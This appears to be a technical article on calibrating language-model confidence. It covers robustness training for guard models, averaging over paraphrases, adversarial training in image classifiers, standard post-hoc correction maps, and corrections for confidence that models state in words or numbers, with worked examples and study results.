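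Someone who needs both stable labels and accurate confidence therefore has to work on both. Robustness training reduced label flips in all six guard models among responses they called unsafe. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the rate fell from 59% to 50%. But among responses they called safe, flips became more common in five of the six models, and the larger LLaMA Guard's rate rose from 0.5% to 1.6%.

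### Averaging over paraphrases

If you can't retrain a model, you can ask it the same question in several wordings and combine the results. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this measures uncertainty better than asking repeatedly in one wording. The experiments used three models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

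The total number of samples was fixed, and only the way they were divided among wordings varied. With 12 samples, for example, the comparison was between 12 answers to one wording and three answers to each of four wordings. The paper's own measure of uncertainty represents each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then computes how widely the answers are spread. Answers that mean nearly the same thing count as close together, so they don't need to be sorted into groups first.

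Spreading the samples over several wordings helped the two post-trained models. These are the AUROCs for 12 samples.

| Model | Questions | One wording, 12 samples | Six wordings, two samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
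| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the best AUROC was 0.874, with four wordings of the question and three samples each. Six samples from six wordings (0.849) also beat 12 samples from one wording, so paraphrasing can save computation. Adding irrelevant text to the question or changing the general instructions helped less than paraphrasing. Raising the randomness of the samples also improved AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate.

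The base version of Llama 2 hardly benefited. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that base models generalize well across wordings and that post-training makes them more sensitive. But with two wordings of each TriviaQA question, differences between the wordings accounted for 34% of the spread in the base model's answers and 38% in the chat model's. The researchers would expect about 17% from a model that ignored wording, so the base model was sensitive too. Variation between wordings doesn't necessarily make a model's uncertainty less informative.

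AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, although Cox and colleagues call it a measure of calibration. Their results show that averaging over paraphrases improves this separation, but not whether the confidence matches accuracy. To test that, you would first need to convert the spread of a set of answers into a probability, using questions with known answers.

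Averaging can make calibration worse. In the example with 100 questions, the model was perfectly calibrated with either wording. If you average the two confidences, the four groups get 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, but their accuracies are 100%, 60%, 60% and 20%. The two middle groups are still calibrated, but the top group's confidence is too low and the bottom group's is too high.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
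|---|---|---|---|
| Either wording alone | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Average, then corrected to match accuracy | 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The average discriminates better because it combines information from both wordings. When both give 0.8, together they are stronger evidence than either alone, so the confidence should be above 0.8. But an average can't exceed its largest input, so it stays at 0.8.

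This isn't a quirk of the example. Let p and q be two calibrated confidences in the same answer, m their average, and y the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Among answers with confidence p, a fraction p are right, so the average of p × y equals the average of p². The same holds for q. The average of m × y is therefore half the average of p² + q², and subtracting the average of m² gives

average of m × (y − m) = ¼ × average of (p − q)²

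If m were calibrated, the left side would be 0, which is possible only if p and q are always equal. Otherwise the left side is positive, so y − m tends to rise with m, and high values of m tend to be too low and low values too high. Statisticians call such forecasts underconfident, although their overall average still matches the accuracy. Ranjan and Gneiting proved a more general version of this result in 2010, for weighted averages of any number of forecasts.

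Averaging improves the Brier score by the same quantity, a quarter of the average squared disagreement (0.02 in the example), compared with using one wording at random. The more the wordings disagree, the more averaging helps and the more the average needs correcting afterwards.

This also applies to semantic confidence. If you collect the same number of samples for each wording, the share of all samples that give a certain answer is the average of the shares for the separate wordings. It is therefore better to fit any correction after combining the wordings, because if you calibrate each wording first and then average, the result will be too close to the middle.

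This pull towards the middle can happen to help an overconfident model, but its size depends on how much the wordings disagree, not on how overconfident the model is. If the model's confidence is 0.95 for every wording and it is right 80% of the time, the average is still 0.95.

Training a guard model towards a central score for all paraphrases is similar to teaching it the average. This may partly explain why Granite Guardian went from fairly well calibrated to underconfident.

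### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers studied the same question earlier in image classifiers. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker can search for such changes. *Adversarial training* is meant to protect against these attacks by including altered images in the training data.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured how large a change to each test image was needed to alter a classifier's prediction. They sorted the images into ten groups by this measure and compared confidence with accuracy in each. Predictions were generally most overconfident for the images that were easiest to attack, while the ECE for the hardest was close to 0. On ImageNet, the largest of their three datasets, predictions for the very easiest images to attack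 were instead fairly well calibrated.

This comparison between images within one ordinary model shows that fragility is a useful warning sign, but not that removing it would calibrate the model. Qin and colleagues trained the model to be less confident on the fragile groups, rather than to be more robust. They adjusted the size of the reduction by comparing confidence with accuracy on separate labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this reduced the ECE from 0.025 to 0.006, compared with 0.012 for the same method without the fragility groups. On corrupted versions of the photographs, the ECE was 0.167 for the ordinary model, 0.096 without the groups and 0.064 with them.

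So fragility added useful information, but the labels determined how much to adjust confidence. In the same experiments, a form of adversarial training that lowers confidence on attacked images barely changed the ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.024). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it raised the ECE from 0.061 to 0.080.

Other adversarially trained models have much larger calibration errors. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) examined many CIFAR-10 classifiers that resist attacks in which every pixel can change slightly. Their ECE on normal images averaged 0.21 and reached 0.70, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary classifier. Nearly all of them were underconfident. Temperature scaling considerably narrowed the gap with ordinary classifiers but didn't close it.

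A likely reason is that adversarial training fits a model's confidence to attacked images. One of the best classifiers in the collection was right on 92% of normal images and 67% of attacked ones. If it were only as confident on normal images as its accuracy on attacked ones justified, it would be underconfident by about 25 points. This would also explain why the type of attack matters. Croce and colleagues found that classifiers trained against attacks that limit the total change to the image could be better calibrated than the ordinary model, but this advantage disappeared once they applied temperature scaling to both.

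Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary versions of the same designs and found the robust ones consistently less overconfident. This is compatible with the underconfidence in RobustBench, because they define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. A perfectly calibrated model that always reports 0.72 would score 0.72 on this measure, and an underconfident model would score lower. They also note that the robust models weren't always better calibrated on normal images.

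Their ECE figures are hard to use. The average is 0.67 for ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for robust ones. An ordinary classifier is right on more than 90% of these images, so it can't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. The 0.67 must measure something else or contain an error.

Comparing models' confidence in their right and wrong predictions is more informative. On normal images, confidence distinguished right predictions from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary models. On images altered by a type of attack common in adversarial training, it did so only in the robust models. Models with either of two unusual designs had low confidence in both right and wrong predictions, with or without adversarial training, so some of the underconfidence in collections of robust models may come from their design.

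### When bad calibration looks like robustness

Extreme miscalibration can also make a text classifier appear robust. Many attacks change one word at a time and keep the changes that lower the classifier's confidence most, so they fail if the confidence hardly moves.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and its log-odds for a sentence are 40. A well-chosen synonym lowers them to 30, which is progress for the attacker. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities at both values to exactly 1, so the attack measures no change and may stop. Dividing the log-odds by 20 first gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.82, a drop that the attack can measure.

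As with the guard models, dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change any label. The same sentences fool the classifier before and after, so it only seemed robust because the attack failed to find them. Developers can cause this effect by accident, for example with a training method that makes confidence extreme. Robustness tests should therefore run the attack at several temperatures, especially when a model seems both very robust and very badly calibrated.

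### Repeatable answers

Some recent tests measure whether a model gets the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four related prompts. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts.

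(Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. Four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time.)

This is a better test than checking whether answers agree, because a model that repeats the same mistake fails it. But the scores depend only on whether answers are right, not on the model's confidence. A model could answer every question correctly while stating a confidence of 0.6 each time. Another could get a tenth of the questions wrong but give low confidence to exactly those answers, which would make it much safer to use than its score suggests.

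### What robustness training can and can't fix

Robustness training is most likely to improve calibration when a model is overconfident and its scores vary a lot with wording. The training moves the scores towards a common value, which makes the extreme ones more moderate, as seems to have happened with LLaMA Guard. It can also improve calibration if it makes the model more accurate without raising its confidence. If attacks or corrupted inputs are common in use and resemble those the robust model was trained on, its confidence may be more reliable than an ordinary model's.

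Another promising approach adds a robustness penalty to ordinary training on labelled examples. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) introduces JacHess, which makes a model's internal representations change more smoothly as the input changes. It penalises how fast the representations change (the Jacobian) and how fast that rate itself changes (the Hessian). The penalty can use unlabelled text, but the usual training loss still compares the model's predictions with the right answers.

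Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, reports that JacHess made language models more robust to small changes in their word representations and to masked words, and improved their calibration on GLUE, an older collection of language tasks. The improvement in calibration is less surprising here because JacHess, unlike the guard models' training, keeps a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

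Instability can also be useful for calibration without any robustness training. Qin and colleagues used it to decide where an image classifier should be less confident, and CaliDist uses it as a signal for language models.

Several causes of miscalibration remain even if a model's output is the same under every wording:

- Popular misconceptions, which a model can repeat in every wording.
- Rewards for correct answers, which can make a model's samples agree more than its accuracy justifies.
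- Stated confidence that responds too little to difficulty. Two wordings of one question are usually about equally hard, so making them agree doesn't help.
- Relevant facts that the model doesn't know, however you phrase the question.
- A confidence scale that is wrong throughout, which only a comparison with known answers can reveal.

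## How do the standard post-hoc corrections work?

The standard post-hoc corrections all follow much the same procedure:

1. Collect questions like those the model will face in use. Record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Set some of these questions aside for testing. The rest are the calibration set.
3. Fit a function, or *map*, from the old confidence to a new one on the calibration set.
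4. Freeze the map, apply it to the test questions and measure calibration there.

The calibration set must not include examples the model was trained on. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) fitted a map on the same examples they had used to fine-tune a model. The map changed nothing, because fine-tuning had already calibrated the model on those examples, though not on new ones.

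If there are too few questions for separate fitting and test sets, you can use cross-validation. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, had only 684 usable questions in one dataset, so they divided them into ten parts. They fitted each map on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, rotating the parts so that every question was tested with a map fitted without it.

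The methods differ in the shape of the map, but most fit it by minimizing log loss on the calibration set. Minimizing ECE instead would be a mistake, because a map that gives every answer the same confidence can bring ECE to zero.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling fits one number, T:

new confidence = σ(z / T)

where z is the log-odds of the old confidence and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. The log loss has a single minimum as a function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value almost instantly.

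*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made temperature scaling popular. In it, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared several corrections on image and document classifiers, and found that temperature scaling, the simplest, was surprisingly effective on most datasets.

For the imaginary model with 100 answers, the best T is 1.98, which roughly halves the log-odds. Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so odds of 19 to 1 (a confidence of 0.95) become about 4.4 to 1 (0.81). A confidence of 0.75 becomes 0.63, and 0.55 becomes 0.53. The ECE falls from 0.09 to about 0.03.

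Most of the remaining error is in the middle group, which is right 70% of the time and now has a confidence of 0.63. It was overconfident by 5 points and is now underconfident by 7. The 50 answers at 0.95 largely determine T, because there are more of them and their log-odds are larger, and the T that corrects them is too high for the other answers.

A more serious limit is that temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. This limit affects the guard model ShieldGemma, and it also applies to stated confidence. In one test in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a small model's ECE only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008.

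You also have to cap any confidence of exactly 1 first, for example at 0.9999, because its log-odds are infinite.

### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling adds a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

new confidence = σ(a × z + b)

When b = 0, Platt scaling is temperature scaling with a = 1/T. The shift b lets confidence cross 0.5 and makes the average confidence equal the accuracy on the calibration set, which temperature scaling doesn't guarantee. For the 100 answers, the best values are a = 0.40 and b = 0.26, and the ECE falls to 0.02.

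Platt scaling fails when the relationship between old and correct log-odds isn't close to a straight line, for example when a model is overconfident only at the top of its range. John Platt designed the method for classifiers whose scores aren't probabilities, and some programs apply it to the probability p instead of the log-odds z. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of post-hoc corrections, tested both versions and found that the one using p made many already decent classifiers worse. One reason may be that no choice of a and b in that version leaves every confidence unchanged, so it distorts even a perfectly calibrated model.

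Beta calibration uses three numbers:

new confidence = σ(a × ln(p) − b × ln(1 − p) + c)

The term with ln(p) matters most near 0 and the term with ln(1 − p) matters most near 1, so the method can correct the two ends of the scale differently. If a = b, the method reduces to Platt scaling. The usual version doesn't allow a or b to be negative, so the map never decreases. The map is a smooth curve that can't follow a dip or bump in the middle of the scale.

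### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

The other two standard methods don't assume a formula for the curve. Histogram binning divides the confidence scale into bins, typically about ten, and replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy on the calibration set. A bin with few answers gets an unreliable value, and an empty one needs a default such as the overall accuracy. The corrected confidence can also jump at a bin boundary, or fall as the original confidence rises. In another test in *Wired for Overconfidence*, histogram binning raised the ECE from 0.176 to 0.232.

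Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it requires that the new confidence never fall as the old one rises. Among such functions, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it as a kind of histogram binning in which the data determine the bins.

The *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm finds this function. It starts with each answer in its own group, in order of confidence. Whenever a group is less accurate than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined accuracy, then checks whether the merged group is now less accurate than the one before that. Here it is on eight answers:

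| Confidence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New confidence | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The answer at 0.30 is right and the next one is wrong, so they merge into a group with an accuracy of 1/2. The answer at 0.60 is also wrong, so it joins them and the accuracy drops to 1/3. The answers at 0.70 and 0.80 are both right, so neither needs to merge yet. The wrong answer at 0.90 merges with the one at 0.80 to give 1/2, but that is lower than the accuracy of 1 at 0.70, so all three merge and get 2/3.

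The two ends of the table show how isotonic regression overfits. It gives any new answer above 0.95 a confidence of 1 because of a single right answer. If that new answer is wrong, the log loss is infinite.

A variant called *centred isotonic regression* assigns each group's accuracy to the group's average confidence and draws straight lines between these points. The answer at 0.60 then gets about 0.48 instead of 1/3. This variant did better than ordinary isotonic regression in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues.

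### Five maps for the same answers

The table below shows the results of applying all five methods to the 100 answers. The last column shows what each map would do to a confidence of 0.9999, which the model never gave in the calibration set.

| Method | Numbers fitted | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | ECE | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
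| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin (3 bins in use) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per group (3 here) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last three methods fit the data exactly because each has three adjustable numbers to match three accuracies. They would have fit just as exactly if the accuracies had been due to chance. These ECE values are computed on the same answers used to fit the maps, a problem the separate test set is meant to avoid.

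The maps nearly agree at 0.95, but at 0.9999 their outputs range from 0.80 to 0.99, and the calibration set can't be used to tell which is right. This matters for language models because so many of their confidences are close to 1.

### What a map can't change

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores can't change it. Temperature scaling with positive T and Platt scaling with positive a are both strictly increasing functions.

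Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can give them the same confidence. The eight answers above had eight different confidences and now have four. Their AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 because some wrongly ordered pairs became ties, which count as half correct. The map was fitted to these same eight outcomes, so most of the gain would not carry over to new answers, where ties can raise or lower AUROC slightly.

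A map also can't add information about which answers are right. Berta and colleagues point out that it can't increase the resolution of the confidences, only reduce it or leave it unchanged. If the Brier score falls, the improvement must therefore come from calibration. No map can bring the Brier score of the 100 answers below 0.1925 in the long run.

If the original confidence contains no information, the best map is a constant. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, describe an earlier study in which Platt scaling gave program-repair models almost the same confidence in every repair. The ECE of such a model can look excellent, so in these cases Lin and colleagues ignore it and count how many of the ten confidence bins are in use.

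When a question has more than two options, temperature scaling divides the logit of every option by T before applying softmax. As with two options, this never changes the model's answer, but it can change the order of confidences between questions, and therefore AUROC. Suppose the top option on one question has a probability of 0.75, with the rest spread evenly over three others, and the top two options on another question have 0.73 and 0.27. With T = 2, the first confidence falls to 0.50 and the second only to 0.62, so the second answer now has the higher confidence.

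Methods that shift or correct each option separately can change the answer too. This can help when the model favours one option for no good reason, but it can also make the results worse, as it did with the histogram binning that Resin re-examined.

### The other meaning of temperature

Many language model services have a temperature setting, which uses the same formula for a different purpose. It divides the logits before the model picks each token, so it changes what the model writes. A low temperature makes the model pick the most likely token nearly every time, and a high one makes its choices more random.

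In calibration, T only affects the confidence reported for an answer the model has already chosen. Using a fitted T of 2 as the sampling temperature would cause the model to make more errors. With logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four options, for example, it would lower the chance of picking the top option from 61% to 43%.

When confidence is measured by agreement among repeated samples, raising the sampling temperature lowers it, because the samples agree less. A calibration map fitted at one sampling temperature therefore won't suit another.

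### How the methods compare

The largest comparison, by Berta and colleagues, covers almost 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, all for tabular data or images. They ranked methods by how often each achieved a better Brier score than the others. For two-class problems, Platt scaling on the log-odds, beta calibration and a version of Platt scaling with an extra squared term did best on average. Methods based on bins often worsened the Brier score, even though they ranked well on ECE. Nearly all the methods helped with image classifiers, but hardly any consistently improved the probabilities from older kinds of tabular classifier.

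*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on three sets of mathematics problems. One of its confidence measures, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, was far too high. These are some of the ECE values on the easier GSM8K and the harder GSMHard.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
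|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.080 (T = 1.8) | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.091 (T = 2.4) | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65% | 0.304 | 0.071 (T = 1.7) | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSMHard | 32% | 0.637 | 0.100 (T = 2.2) | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94% | 0.062 | 0.044 (T = 3.9) | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 70% | 0.298 | 0.131 (T = 4.5) | 0.077 |

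(Temperature scaling works here even when accuracy is below 50%. The model chooses among thousands of possible tokens rather than two options, so dividing their logits can bring the probability of the chosen one well below 0.5.)

Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and question set. But this comparison favors isotonic regression, because temperature scaling has no shift term and because ECE makes step functions, which isotonic regression produces, look better calibrated than they are, as the results of Berta and colleagues show. Ma and colleagues also tested a second measure of confidence, the probability of "true" when the model checks its own answer. For this measure they compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling, which does have a shift term. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight combinations and isotonic regression in six,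 with one tie. In one case isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076.

Qwen3-4B's results show that a low ECE can mean little. On GSM8K, its uncorrected confidence averaged 1.000 to three decimal places, so it barely varied between answers. A step function fitted to these scores can get a low ECE by giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.94. On another problem set that was easy for Qwen3-4B, the fitted slope for Platt scaling was −0.30. The correction therefore gave lower confidence to answers whose original confidence was higher, yet the ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032.

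### Combining corrections with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence more informative, which a calibration map can't do. Estienne and colleagues studied how to combine fine-tuning with such a map on tasks that sort texts into categories. The number of categories ranged from two (positive and negative film reviews) to 77 (types of question from bank customers). They used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion.

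Without adaptation, the models' probabilities were very poor. Llama's log loss was higher on four of the five tasks than that of a constant forecast based on how common each category is, and on the bank questions it was more than twice as high.

Temperature scaling often didn't help much. Adding a shift for each category worked significantly better, which suggests that the main problem was a mismatch between how often the model predicted each category and how often it occurred. If a model labels too many news stories "sport", the correction has to lower the score for sport, and temperature scaling can't adjust one category separately.

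After fine-tuning, the result reversed, and temperature scaling alone was the best correction. The models had learned how common the categories were, but overfitting had also made them overconfident. Dividing the logits by a single number corrects that kind of overconfidence well.

The difficulty is that both steps need labelled examples, and examples used for the first are useless for the second. Estienne and colleagues solved this by fine-tuning twice:

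1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit T on the other 30%, which this version of the model hasn't seen.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, on all the examples.
4. Apply the T from step 2 to the new model.

This T belongs to a slightly different model, but the approach gave the best or nearly the best log loss and error rate on every task, for both models. The benefits held with as few as 32 examples for the tasks with the fewest categories. The approach assumes that the prompts and the kind of text will stay the same when the model is used.

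Nikas and colleagues tested a similar combination on seven newer models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3.5. They tried three ways of changing the models. *Steering* adds a fixed pattern associated with ambiguity to a model's activations while it answers. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning and DART, a form of fine-tuning that discourages changes unrelated to ambiguity. They then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to the results.

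All four corrections substantially reduced calibration error, and combining them with fine-tuning often reduced it further. When confidence was taken from the probabilities of the answers, both kinds of fine-tuning still had a better AUC-EURO than the original model after the same correction was applied to each. Steering kept its advantage for only one of the seven models. For the other six, it had apparently done little that a simple correction couldn't do. Any new method for improving confidence should also be compared with the original model after correction, because applying a correction takes much less work. The fine-tuning here used about 5,000 labelled examples.

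### How many labelled answers are enough?

A map with more parameters needs more answers to fit, but it can also match the true accuracies more closely. For a rough idea of the trade-off, suppose the imaginary model's true accuracies are 80%, 70% and 55%, and you fit a map to a random sample of its answers. The table shows estimates of how far the Brier score on new answers would be above the best possible value of 0.1925. Without correction, the excess is 0.0120.

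| Labelled answers | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0048 | 0.0085 | 0.0124 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0045 | 0.0062 |
| 300 | 0.0021 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

With 50 answers, histogram binning is slightly worse than doing nothing, because chance affects each bin's accuracy so much. With 1,000 it is the best of the three. Temperature scaling starts well but soon stops improving, since no amount of data lets one number fit all three groups. (It does well here because the model's errors happen to suit it. For a model that is usually wrong, Platt scaling would be better even with 50 answers.)

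Experiments with language models give similar figures. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled answers were enough for large improvements with both temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Wu and colleagues, in the study that introduced BAS, found that isotonic regression was close to its best with 50 to 100 answers and much worse with 25 or fewer. These numbers are lower than the table might suggest, partly because the models were initially so overconfident that even a noisy correction helped a lot. Removing the last few hundredths of ECE takes more examples. Lin and colleagues used between 1,615 and 1,917 to fit Platt scaling for code.

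Labels can be expensive even in these quantities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) points out that checking answers in mathematics or medical diagnosis requires experts.

The number of errors in the sample matters as well as the sample's size. Ma and colleagues found that harder problems needed fewer labelled answers, because a small sample of easy ones contains few confident mistakes. One of their models got 97.2% of the easiest problems right. A random sample of 50 of its answers to those problems has about a 24% chance of containing no errors, and isotonic regression would then raise every confidence to 1. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately including more wrong answers. Each wrong answer then needs less weight when fitting the map, or the model will seem less accurate than it is and the map will make it underconfident.

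## How is confidence corrected when the model states it in words or numbers?

Many commercial services return text without token probabilities, so their users can only fit the standard maps to the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence has some problems that token probabilities don't.

### What makes stated numbers awkward

Models use very few of the possible numbers when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,000 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, but only 79% of those answers were right.

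This crowding limits what any correction can do. A map can turn a stated confidence of 100 into 79, but two thirds of the answers will still share one number. Crowding also makes ECE more sensitive to where the bin boundaries are.

The confidence values that models state most often are nearly always high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. Training one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence lowered its ECE but didn't improve its AUROC, because the model rarely stated low values and so the training had few chances to reward them.

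*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports a similar pattern in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On both question sets, every model's median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Confidence hardly changed with model size, so the larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to their confidence.

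The scale also affects the confidence a model states. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100, the models kept choosing values near the top instead of using the whole range. A reply of 90 means 0.90 on the usual scale but 0.75 on this one, because 90 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were still multiples of five, which make up 20% of the available values. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of the replies from one Qwen3 model were well outside the range.

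A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Compared with 0 to 100, it improved the separation between right and wrong answers by 2% to 10% in all seven models tested (the six above and an older Llama). Dai and Wang measured this separation by splitting the answers at a confidence of 0.9 or 0.95. On scales that end at 5 or 10, only the top value is above either threshold, which may partly explain why those scales did worse. Still, changing the scale is easy, so it is worth trying.

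Rewording the prompt seems to matter less than changing what it asks for. *Provable Limits* retested three models with a reworded prompt, and their median confidence was still between 0.90 and 0.95. Wu and colleagues instead asked for three candidate answers, each with a probability, and used the most probable one. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3's BAS, the score based on deciding whether to answer, from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy barely changed, and the method needs no labelled answers. A map fitted to one prompt or scale may not suit another, so it's best to settle on both before fitting it.

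When a model states its confidence in words, each phrase needs a numerical value. Abbasli and colleagues used a table that assigns 0.65 to "somewhat high", 0.7 to "high" and 1.0 to "very high". These values are guesses about what the model means. With enough labelled answers, you can instead assign each phrase the accuracy of the answers given with it, which is histogram binning with one bin per phrase.

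### Applying softmax twice

For a question with fixed options, you can ask the model to write a probability for each, but the probabilities don't always sum to one. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that are now old. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet produced valid sets of probabilities more than 95% of the time with two or six options, but less often with 60. Mixtral did so 75% of the time with two options, 74% with six and 58% with 60.

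The same study identified a mistake that is easy to make when correcting these numbers. Temperature scaling works on logits, whereas stated probabilities are already on the scale that softmax produces. Feeding them in as if they were logits applies softmax a second time. With K options and T = 1, the highest probability that can come out is

e / (K − 1 + e)

which is 0.73 for two options, 0.35 for six and 0.04 for 60. A model that is 100% sure of one of 60 options therefore ends up with a confidence of 4%.

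Fitting T partly makes up for this, but T then loses its usual meaning. On film reviews, the fitted T was 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence, although the model was overconfident. The corrected values also bunch together at the top of the scale. Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 on two-option questions are right 75% of the time. The faulty method needs T = 0.73 to turn 0.9 into 0.75, and it then turns 0.99 into 0.79 and 0.999 into 0.80. Temperature scaling on the log-odds needs T = 2, and gives 0.91 and 0.97. (With two options, the mistake amounts to a form of Platt scaling on the probability instead of the log-odds.)

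The remedy is to recover approximate logits first, by taking logarithms:

zᵢ = ln(pᵢ) + c

where pᵢ is the stated probability of option i. The constant c can be any number, since it doesn't affect the result. Dividing by T and applying softmax then gives

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

This also makes the probabilities sum to one. You have to replace any stated probability of 0 with a small positive number first.

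With this method, temperature scaling lowered ECE in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on a task with six emotions. Log loss rose in two cases, both for Claude 3 Sonnet on the emotions task. These results compare the corrected probabilities with the original ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the second softmax.

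*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to a single stated confidence s by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as two options with probabilities s and 1 − s. The formula then reduces to ordinary temperature scaling on the log-odds, so correcting a single number requires no special method.

### Which map suits a single stated number?

Temperature scaling is often a poor choice for stated confidence because it can't move a value across 0.5. *Provable Limits* proves that if every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, temperature scaling can't bring the ECE below 0.5 minus the accuracy. Eight of its 22 combinations of model and question set ran into this limit. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model was right on 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling couldn't bring its ECE below 0.276. Its ECE was 0.283 after temperature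 scaling and 0.060 after Platt scaling.

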